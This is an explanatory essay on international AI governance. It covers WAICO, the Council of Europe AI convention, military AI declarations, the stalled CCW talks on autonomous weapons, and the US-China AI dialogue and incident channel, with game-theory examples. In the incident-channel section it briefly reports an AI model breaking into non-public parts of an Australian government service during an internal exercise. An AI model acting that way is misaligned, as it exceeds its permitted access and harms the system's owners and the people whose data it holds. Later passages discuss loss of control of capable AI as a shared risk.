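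The agreement confines WAICO to civilian AI. Magliveras says its functions include matching supply and demand for AI among members, training people, coordinating technical standards and supporting open-source development. Members will pay contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. A council will decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. If only three countries ratify, two will make a quorum, so Magliveras warns that WAICO could begin as little more than a bilateral arrangement.

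Little of WAICO's work tempts members to cheat. A country that receives training or software gains by using it, and a country that offers them wins customers and influence. In Keohane's terms, most of this work is closer to harmony than to cooperation, because members can help one another without changing policies that conflict. Common technical standards could require harder adjustments, but members have not written any yet.

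WAICO may attract countries that the older bodies left out. In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven important initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 took part in none. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared 15 AI instruments and institutions and found that those that choose members by shared values emphasise rights and safety, while those open to any state are more willing to emphasise sovereignty and development. WAICO was designed to be open to every state, whatever its political system. On this account, the United States and China lead different civilian groups, and the growth of either group is weak evidence of whether the two countries will accept common rules.

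Guey and colleagues also gave each case one point for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The EU's AI Act scored 5, the OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention 4, and the UN bodies and the G7 process 3. WAICO scored 1, but it was still a proposal in June 2026. The agreement countries signed a month later provides for all five features, so WAICO would now score 5 on paper before it has done any work. The score measures how well organised a body is, so one that inspected laboratories would score the same as an equally organised one that held conferences.

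### What the binding texts leave out

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the AI convention over two years with 11 other countries, including the United States, Japan and Israel, according to Crowell & Moring's *Council of Europe's First Legally Binding International Treaty on AI*. Countries that ratify it will have to assess AI systems for risks to human rights and democracy, and give people a way to complain when a system violates their rights.

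The convention, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), has separate exclusions for national security and defence. A member "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security, on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The defence exclusion has no such condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

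Suppose a country's passport office and its intelligence service use the same face-recognition program. The passport office must assess the risks and offer a remedy to people the program misidentifies. The intelligence service can avoid these duties if it uses the program to protect national security.

The convention has other large gaps. According to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, it does not cover research and development on systems not yet generally available, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It covers AI used by public authorities and by companies acting for them, but governments can choose how to deal with the rest of the private sector, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. A private laboratory training a powerful model could therefore fall largely outside the convention,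 even if it had no military ties.

The EU's AI Act is a law, not a treaty between rivals, but it has a similar exclusion. It does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The word "exclusively" makes this exclusion narrower than the convention's. A company that sells the same system to an army and a bank has to comply with the act because the bank's use is civilian, though the army's own use remains exempt.

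Magliveras notes that no country had ratified the convention by late August 2026, although the United States, Britain and the EU had signed it in September 2024. The European Commission proposed in June 2025 that the EU conclude it. Ratification would change little inside the EU, which plans to carry out its duties mainly through the AI Act. It would matter more in countries without such a law.

### Military declarations

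The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a call to action that both the United States and China endorsed. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the call describes AI in much the same terms as civilian declarations do: AI is changing the world, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both opportunities and risks. Governments can evidently agree on these general points about military AI too.

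The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, adopted a "blueprint" that favoured human oversight and accountability but left technical standards, enforcement and rules on autonomous weapons to each country, as *International Guidelines for Military AI* reports. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China did not sign, though they have made bilateral statements on military AI. The declaration affirms that people remain responsible for AI weapons and encourages clear chains of command, testing and training.

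The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. Countries that endorse it say they will review AI weapons for legality, have senior officials supervise the most consequential uses, and make sure people can switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. These commitments are specific, but they largely match rules the American military already had. An early version also said that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other countries endorsed left this out.

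The General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against, and passed two more on military AI in 2025. The 2024 resolution is non-binding, like the civilian ones, and asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding principles.

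The CCW has a charter, a small secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, so it would score 5 on the scale of organisation that Guey and colleagues used. Yet its latest protocol is from 2003. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

On 29 October 2026, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Peru's ambassador had already proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028.

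The CCW's review conference began in Geneva on 16 November. A clear majority backed the proposal early in the week, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters weakened it as they tried to win over Russia and the United States. By Thursday evening someone had suggested that members "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate". On Friday the planned protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called for negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but no longer guaranteed that it would be a treaty. Russia objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

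The members approved that version. A group of experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover such weapons. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that it included no clear mandate for binding rules. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks supporters will now have to pursue one elsewhere.

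### Do the stakes explain the gap?

If Lipson is right, we should expect governments to be most reluctant to make promises when a rival's cheating could lose them a war. At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". They wanted responsible limits on military AI but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted. They would also struggle to prove that an adversary had broken its promise.

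Landmines show what happens when the expected loss rises. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has more than 160 members, but Russia never joined. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made it seem more dangerous to fight without a weapon that the enemy had, though the treaty itself had not changed since these countries joined.

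The fear of being cheated is a weaker explanation for the result in Geneva. A government that feared only this would have had some reason to negotiate, since it could have asked for inspections and vetoed any treaty that lacked them. But Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate". It may have worried that the pressure to accept a treaty would grow once talks began, or it may prefer a world where everybody can have autonomous weapons to one where nobody can.

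In that case Russia is in what game theorists call "deadlock" rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection (P) is worth more to it than mutual cooperation (R). Suppose that cheating a cooperator is worth 5, mutual cooperation 3 and mutual defection 4. The government must then give the next round a weight of (5 − 3)/(5 − 4), or 2, which is impossible because it would have to value that round twice as much as the present one. Better monitoring wouldn't help either.

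Russia's claim that existing law is sufficient is consistent with deadlock, but a government that feared cheating might make the same claim. A reliable way to verify compliance would help distinguish the two, because it should make a government more willing to talk only if fear of cheating was holding it back. Nobody has yet found such a method for autonomous weapons.

High stakes also fail to explain some of what happened with civilian AI. A country that ratified the Council of Europe convention would be in no danger if its neighbour broke the rules, yet no country ratified it in nearly two years. The United States voted against the members of a UN panel that could do little more than write reports. Under President Biden, it had led the Political Declaration, endorsed the first two REAIM texts and signed the convention. Under President Trump, it became much warier of such agreements. The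 military risks of AI may have grown in those years, but the change of government in Washington is a simpler explanation because it accounts for American behaviour on both civilian and military AI.

### Are civilian agreements just cheap?

Downs and his colleagues warned that states can easily keep agreements that require little. Most of the civilian agreements require little, and those that require more tend to have fewer members. The voluntary New Delhi declaration attracted nearly 90 endorsements, while the Council of Europe convention, which would create legal duties, had no ratifications.

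Votes on autonomous weapons follow the same pattern. In October, 163 countries supported a resolution that left open whether the new instrument would be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2026) counts only 98 in favour of a binding one, and JURIST notes that some of these were only open to negotiating it. The figures come from different meetings with different memberships, so they are not strictly comparable. Many of the 163 also have no advanced autonomous weapons, so they had little to lose by supporting the resolution.

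Declarations on military AI are shallow too, so shallow content alone cannot explain why civilian agreements have done better. In February 2026, the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration on civilian AI but refused the A Coruña summit's declaration on military AI. The summits took place within three weeks of each other. Neither declaration was binding, and neither exposed the two countries to an immediate loss if another country ignored it.

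The military declaration was somewhat more demanding. Reuters reported from A Coruña that the declaration, though voluntary, was more concrete than its predecessors, which made some governments uncomfortable. Delegates also said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitate. Governments may treat such a declaration as a first step towards law, or expect critics to quote it when a weapon goes wrong. If so, the stakes matter even for shallow agreements. Governments have less reason to worry about what a promise to share useful software might lead to.

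The EU's AI Act is an exception because it is both deep and binding. Companies that break it risk large fines, and the EU's courts can settle disputes. The EU's 27 member countries already shared a market and a legal system, so they did not have to build enforcement from scratch. This fits the argument by Downs and his colleagues that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. No institution for military AI has similar enforcement, and rivals such as the United States and Russia have no common court that either would trust to rule on its weapons.

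### Did the exclusions buy members?

All the civilian bodies and treaties created specifically for AI since 2024 leave out military uses: the UN panel and Global Dialogue, the Council of Europe convention and WAICO. A voluntary declaration has less need of such an exclusion, because governments can ignore the declaration without breaking a rule. This suggests that governments demand exclusions when they are about to create legal duties or a permanent organisation. A study by the Berlin think tank GPPi describes the Council of Europe convention as a mixture of binding commitments and concessions that negotiators made to reach consensus. The United States, Britain and Israel would probably have found it much harder to sign if the convention had covered their intelligence services and armies.

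However, negotiators largely inherited the defence exclusion rather than making a new concession. The Council of Europe's founding statute put national defence outside the organisation's scope in 1949. The EU's treaties likewise leave national security to member countries, which limited what the AI Act could cover.

The AI convention's exclusion for national security was more of a choice, because its negotiators could have followed the example of the European Convention on Human Rights. That convention, the Council of Europe's best-known treaty, applies to intelligence services, and its court has ruled on secret surveillance many times. Leaving out the hardest subject makes it easier for a country to join but does not give it a reason to. The AI convention's exclusion may have helped to win signatures, but it did not bring quick ratifications, and WAICO's civilian mandate did not persuade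 the United States to join.

The exclusions also distort the comparison between civilian and military AI. The civilian agreements leave out the questions most likely to divide governments, so those agreements were bound to look more successful. A fairer test would be an agreement that covered both civilian and military uses of the same models, but governments have not tried to write a binding one.

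Decision rules explain another part of the gap. The General Assembly could appoint the UN panel over American objections because it votes by majority. The CCW works by consensus, so Russia alone could block the word "negotiate". Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could avoid this by negotiating outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A treaty made this way would give military AI a binding agreement, as civilian AI already has, but would not restrain the countries with the most advanced weapons.

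## What did the United States and China gain by discussing AI safety in their trade talks?

The United States and China both stayed out of the 2026 declaration on military AI, but they discussed the dangers of AI directly with each other that year. Economic officials did much of the negotiating. In September, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles trade with the United States, added AI to a round of trade talks. By late November, the two governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and Bessent had described an understanding on military AI. If governments cooperate more easily on trade than on arms, giving a security problem to their trade negotiators might make it easier to manage.

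### The first attempt

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that both governments spoke well of the discussion and signalled interest in another, but issued no joint statement and started no joint project. They did not hold a second round.

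In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make those decisions, and it included no way to verify compliance. But it was clear, and both governments published it.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A week earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue led by Bessent, according to a commentary from Fudan University. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry announced after the visit that the leaders had agreed to hold one. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. The White House called two new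 bodies the "cornerstone" of the summit: a Board of Trade, to manage trade in "non-sensitive goods", and a Board of Investment.

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence, after the economic business. China's commerce ministry later described the AI discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, which was then in its eighth round (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on setting up an incident channel. The United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence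 dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. The White House called AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said both leaders had agreed to use that name. The Chinese announcement still called it artificial intelligence (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)).

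The American government also set a limit on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Chinese foreign ministry said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, and called the bilateral dialogue integral to a relationship of "strategic stability" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). It thus connected the AI talks with the whole relationship, although another Chinese ministry had placed them under trade.

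*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent described a fuller agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control. This would go further than an incident channel, because it would involve information that Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals would find harder to share.

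Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne reports that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

The next session of the AI dialogue was also due in November, but the governments had still not announced a date on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By early December, neither government appears to have reported a session separate from the Shenzhen meeting. Officials may have treated that meeting as the November exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue, or they may have met quietly or postponed the session.

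The two governments' accounts overlap most on what they announced in Washington.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May | Trade and investment deals; no mention of AI | The leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| AI dialogue, September | To discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | To discuss risks and benefits, with the next round in November |
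| Incident channel, September | For "SI incidents", without a definition | For "AI-related incidents", without a definition |
| Agenda for November | Alerts, testing before release, and human control | Risks and benefits, without further detail |
| Shenzhen meeting, November | The leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions | Xi called for human control of AI; apparently no confirmation of a military understanding |

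### What did the leaders agree about military AI?

Bessent worded the understanding in at least two ways. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Suppose a general orders a bombing campaign and an AI system then picks a thousand targets that nobody checks. The campaign satisfies the second wording because a person launched it, but it breaks the first because no person was involved in choosing the targets. The second wording would barely restrict either army, since generals and political leaders already order major operations. The first could require both armies to change how they plan to use drones and missile defences, some of which have to react faster than a person can.

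Even the word "involved" could mean that a person must approve each strike, or only that a person watches a screen and can stop one. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions "other safeguards" without naming any. On 28 November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

China may well hold the same view. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Xi's call was general and made no promise about particular military decisions. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but it is firmer because each government could later quote the other's own words. If a Chinese AI system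 attacked a ship without human direction, the United States could quote only Bessent, not a Chinese official.

### What would happen after an alert?

The public statements about the incident channel also don't specify who would staff it, which incidents a government should report, or what the other should do after an alert, as EconoTimes points out. OpenAI has disclosed an incident that shows why the reporting criteria matter. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models broke into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The announcements don't specify whether Washington should report to Beijing when an American company's model breaks into a third country's government computers.

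EconoTimes also describes an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who cites the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example. But he argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university centre that studies international security, contains a similar warning about cyber incidents.

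An alert is useful only if the government that receives it can believe it. Suppose that half of the serious intrusions by one country's AI into the other's networks are accidents and half are deliberate attacks, and that governments report 80% of the accidents and falsely report 20% of the attacks as accidents. Out of 100 intrusions, the victim would receive 40 honest alerts and 10 false ones, so an intrusion that came with an alert would have an 80% chance of being an accident. If governments falsely reported 80% of their attacks as accidents, the victim would receive 40 alerts of each kind, and that chance would be 50%, the same as before the alert.

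Once governments have a channel for reporting accidents, an unreported intrusion becomes more alarming. In the first case, 10 accidents and 40 attacks go unreported, so an unreported intrusion has an 80% chance of being deliberate. If a company hides an accident from its own government, the victim could therefore mistake it for an attack. To avoid this, each government would need a way to find out quickly about failures in its own country's laboratories.

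A government could make its alerts more credible by attaching records of what the model had done. But those records might reveal how the model works or which weaknesses it exploited, which raises the disclosure problem again. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could slow even those. Small exchanges would also give each government a record of the other's honesty, which would be valuable in a serious incident.

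### Did the trade talks help?

Bessent and He Lifeng already had a working trade mechanism, which they had created in Geneva in May 2025 to end that spring's tariff war. The AI discussion took place in its eighth round. The foreign-policy officials who discussed AI in 2024 had met only once. Including AI in frequent trade talks gives the two countries regular occasions to discuss it, and the officials leading the talks have other reasons to keep attending.

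Trade talks may also survive political quarrels better. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled or suspended talks and cooperation with the United States on eight subjects, including military coordination and climate change but not trade. In July 2024 China halted talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling arms to Taiwan. China loses little by suspending an arms control dialogue that it was already reluctant to hold, whereas suspending trade talks could bring new tariffs on its exports. Discussing AI in trade talks could therefore protect those discussions from the next dispute.

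Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level talks as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). This fits Lipson's point about the same offices dealing with one another year after year.

In principle, trade negotiators can also offer farm purchases or lower tariffs in exchange for concessions on AI, but no public evidence shows that Bessent or He Lifeng did so. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States extended its chip controls to rented computing, so China did not receive easier access to chips in return for discussing safety. China still went ahead with the meeting, which suggests that the two governments kept AI safety separate from their dispute over chips, nearly the opposite of issue linkage.

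The Board of Trade did not help either, because Washington and Beijing limited it to non-sensitive goods, such as holiday decorations. Governments have similarly left military uses out of agreements on civilian AI. The AI talks used the same negotiators as the board but not its rules or working groups.

The board's work on the planned tariff cuts went slowly. In September the White House said the board had begun operating that week, but the Chinese commerce ministry said it first met on 13 November, by video, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. American officials said before Trump's trip that he would announce no board agreements in Shenzhen. They apparently left the tariff cuts for the leaders' next meeting, in Miami in mid-December. So, at least in Bessent's account, the leaders reached an understanding on military AI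 before they had settled the tariffs on goods such as holiday decorations.

Economic cooperation can still be easier despite this order, because the military understanding was shallower than a tariff agreement. A tariff cut requires the two governments to choose products and rates, and each choice exposes some producer to foreign competition. The military understanding was one sentence that listed no weapons and required neither government to give any up, so officials found it easier to finish than a long schedule of tariffs. Rules for particular AI weapons would probably have taken them much longer, as the talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have.

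George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. He thought both sides might want to start with something easy that produces results and builds trust. If he is right, trade could help AI diplomacy even if no deal links the two. This is a reasonable hope, but decades of enormous trade have not prevented the two countries' present distrust.

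Handing AI to economic officials also has drawbacks. Neither Bessent nor He Lifeng commands an army or runs an AI laboratory, so other people would have to carry out whatever they agreed. A channel attached to trade talks might close if the talks break down, and the tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has its own staff, is tested regularly, and does not depend on good relations between the two governments. Trade negotiators could create an AI channel with the same independence, but neither government has announced such an arrangement.

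### Would they have agreed anyway?

The AI results require little of either government. Officials can attend a dialogue without changing any policy. The channel, as announced, lets each government send a warning but does not oblige it to, so it would be hard to cheat. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be riskier, and there is no public sign of progress on it.

The results required little of the two governments, but that cannot fully explain why they agreed. The same results would have required just as little in 2025, when the governments agreed to nothing of the kind, and the 2024 dialogue lapsed even though it also required little. Something else must have made them more willing to agree.

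Security incidents could explain why Bessent pressed for an incident channel in September. AI models had begun breaking into real computer systems, and Bessent alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models were used in cyberattacks. But incidents don't explain the dialogue well, because the leaders had agreed to it in May, before OpenAI's model entered the Australian service. Neither government appears to have cited a particular incident when it announced the channel. If fear of accidents had been the main motive, the two governments would probably also have agreed quickly on what counts as an incident.

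The leaders' wish for a calm year explains more of the timing. They planned four meetings in 2026, and in May they promised to support each other as hosts of that autumn's summits in Shenzhen and Miami. They needed something to announce at each meeting. In Washington they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026). They also extended their trade truce by two months, and China's foreign ministry said that the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The memorandum weakens the case that the trade talks produced the AI results, because it moved forward at the same summit even though its subject was purely military. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons had also needed no help from trade negotiators.

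Some specialists were doubtful from the start. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of reactions to the May summit, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They were writing a few hours before the White House announced the dialogue and the channel, but neither government has since published a signed text on AI. They urged the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis. That habit is most likely to form in the trade talks, because Bessent and He Lifeng have to keep meeting. There is little evidence that the trade talks had a larger effect. The leaders' good relations in 2026 could have produced the same announcements through their foreign ministries.

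## Can institutions choose the framing, and which serves them better?

The United States and China changed the framing of their AI talks when they moved them from diplomats to economic officials. Framing here means whether governments present and handle an issue as one of commerce, security or safety. It cannot change what a chip or a model can do. Whichever ministry is in charge, a cluster that trains a medical model could also train a military one, and an inspector who examined it would learn the same secrets.

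Framing can change who takes part in negotiations, which gains they compare and what information they think they can safely share. A trade ministry looks at sales and jobs, while a defence ministry asks what the buyer could do with the goods. For the same shipment of chips, the two may put different values on k, the weight that Grieco's formula gives to the gap between a state's own gain and its partner's. Talks about technical standards include engineers and companies from many countries, while security talks bring in intelligence agencies, which may classify test results that engineers would have published.

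Framing also affects which laws apply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that civilian AI rules in its sample frequently exclude defence and national security, as the EU's AI Act does. Governments often regulate those uses through unpublished rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether any rules exist. A government can therefore remove a system from public scrutiny by reclassifying it as a security matter.

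The choice of negotiators has lasting effects. Lipson observed that working through separate agencies strengthens ties within an issue but weakens connections across issues. Cooperation across many issues needs more centralised national control. Giving one office responsibility for AI therefore favours steady, narrow cooperation, while a bargain that trades chips for restraint needs a leader who can overrule several ministries.

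Governments have more freedom to choose a framing than the institutions they create. The founding agreement of China's new AI organisation limits it to civilian AI, and the convention under which governments discuss autonomous weapons covers only weapons. Governments can rename their own agencies. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept testing models. But no government can choose the framing for its rival. If Washington presents a safety standard as a commercial matter and Beijing thinks it is meant to hold China back, Chinese officials will guard their information as they would in arms talks.

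### Market access in return for safety rules

The commercial strategy lets countries sell into a large market only if they regulate AI properly. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check whether each country's regulation met international standards. It would certify whole countries, not firms or AI projects. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell specialised chips to those countries. The proposal is modelled on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering.

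An example shows how the standards could spread. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from exporting goods that use AI, and meeting the standards would cost it $3 billion. If certified countries buy a fifth of those exports, staying out costs $2 billion and the country stays out. If they buy two-fifths, staying out costs $4 billion and it joins. Each new member adds to the market that outsiders lose. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could begin with only a partial consensus on minimum standards. The example suggests that these first members would need large markets.

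The proposal's main attraction is enforcement, because governments already know how to close a market and can do so without risking war. Under a stronger version of the proposal, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before the organisation certified it. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and members would have to act together to stop them. Most civilian AI agreements have no comparable enforcement mechanism.

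However, the countries whose AI matters most are also the best able to resist a threat to close markets. China answered American tariffs by restricting rare earth exports, and could do the same to countries that refused its goods. Ahmed and Chorev (2026) write in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that governments increasingly regard deep interdependence as a vulnerability and are organising policy around autonomy. Such a threat would give them another reason to depend less on those markets. The strategy might therefore work on countries with little advanced AI but fail on the United States and China.

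Customs officers would also struggle to apply the import ban, because a machine part looks the same whether or not an uncertified model helped design it. Certifying countries instead of models would make this easier, since an officer can check where a part came from. But companies in certified countries can download Chinese open-weight models and build them into their own products, and a strict ban would cover those products too.

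Trade law is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because governments can defend a safety measure more easily than one that protects jobs. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* argues that World Trade Organization rules prohibit many of the trade measures governments might use to protect workers from AI, or leave their legality uncertain. da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, adds that discussion of AI at the WTO has mostly concerned e-commerce. A close precedent for a safety measure is the United States' ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban in 1998 because the United States had applied it unfairly, but accepted it in 2001, after the United States had made certification more flexible and tried to negotiate a turtle agreement.

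Supporters of certification can answer that it could be worthwhile without binding the two leading powers at once. A company in an uncertified country might press its government to adopt the standards so it could keep selling abroad. This is most plausible for ordinary products. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect it to need a different approach. Certification would therefore not cover a government's own most dangerous systems.

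### A danger that both sides share

Arms controllers argued that nuclear war would be a disaster for whoever started it, and that rivals therefore had a common interest in limits. Advocates of AI safety make a similar argument about losing control of very capable systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish this danger from the older dangers that a country might lose the race or that the race might cause a war. If people lost control of AI, the country that won the race would suffer along with the rest.

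A shared danger can make restraint a country's better choice, but only if it expects its rival to hold back too. In the payoffs used earlier, a country gets 5 for cheating a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated. Here, defection means racing to build a dangerous system. Suppose that if either country races, both suffer an expected harm of H, which is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage it would do. A country that expects its rival to hold back gets 3 by holding back and 5 − H by racing, so restraint is better if H is above 2. If it expects its rival to race, it faces the danger either way, and it will race too because racing gives 1 − H and restraint gives −H.

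Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a single round, a country should hold back if the chance p that its rival will do so satisfies

p ≥ 1/(H − 1)

If H is 3, the country needs to be 50% sure that its rival will show restraint, and if H is 11, only 10% sure. In an ordinary one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, no amount of confidence would justify restraint. The example assumes that a second racing country adds nothing to the danger. If it did, restraint could make sense even for a country that expected its rival to race.

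Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have modelled the contest similarly, with each state weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks of speeding up. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a related RAND model to include accumulating dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI.

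These results depend on what both governments believe, so persuading one is not enough. If American leaders put H at 11 and Chinese leaders put it at 1, China will race regardless of what it expects the United States to do, and an American government that knows this will race too. Scientists from both countries could help by publishing joint assessments, since a warning from a rival's laboratory alone is easy to dismiss as a trick.

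The first attempt to control nuclear weapons internationally failed although many leaders agreed about the danger. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have taken over dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. China could similarly see a proposal to stop AI development while the United States is ahead as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

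Waiting for equality would not solve this problem, because nobody could be sure when it had arrived. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Both sides might believe they were ahead, or about to fall behind.

Negotiators can avoid some of this problem by focusing on a danger that is the same for both countries, whichever one leads in AI. For example, neither the United States nor China wants a terrorist to use an AI model to design a disease. They could agree to guard against that without settling who is ahead, but they would have to settle that question to agree on a general halt.

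### When a warning becomes a race

A warning that AI could give someone overwhelming power is an argument both for restraint and for getting that power first. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised this problem in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They thought that talk of a race could make cooperation harder and encourage developers to neglect safety, even if no race existed.

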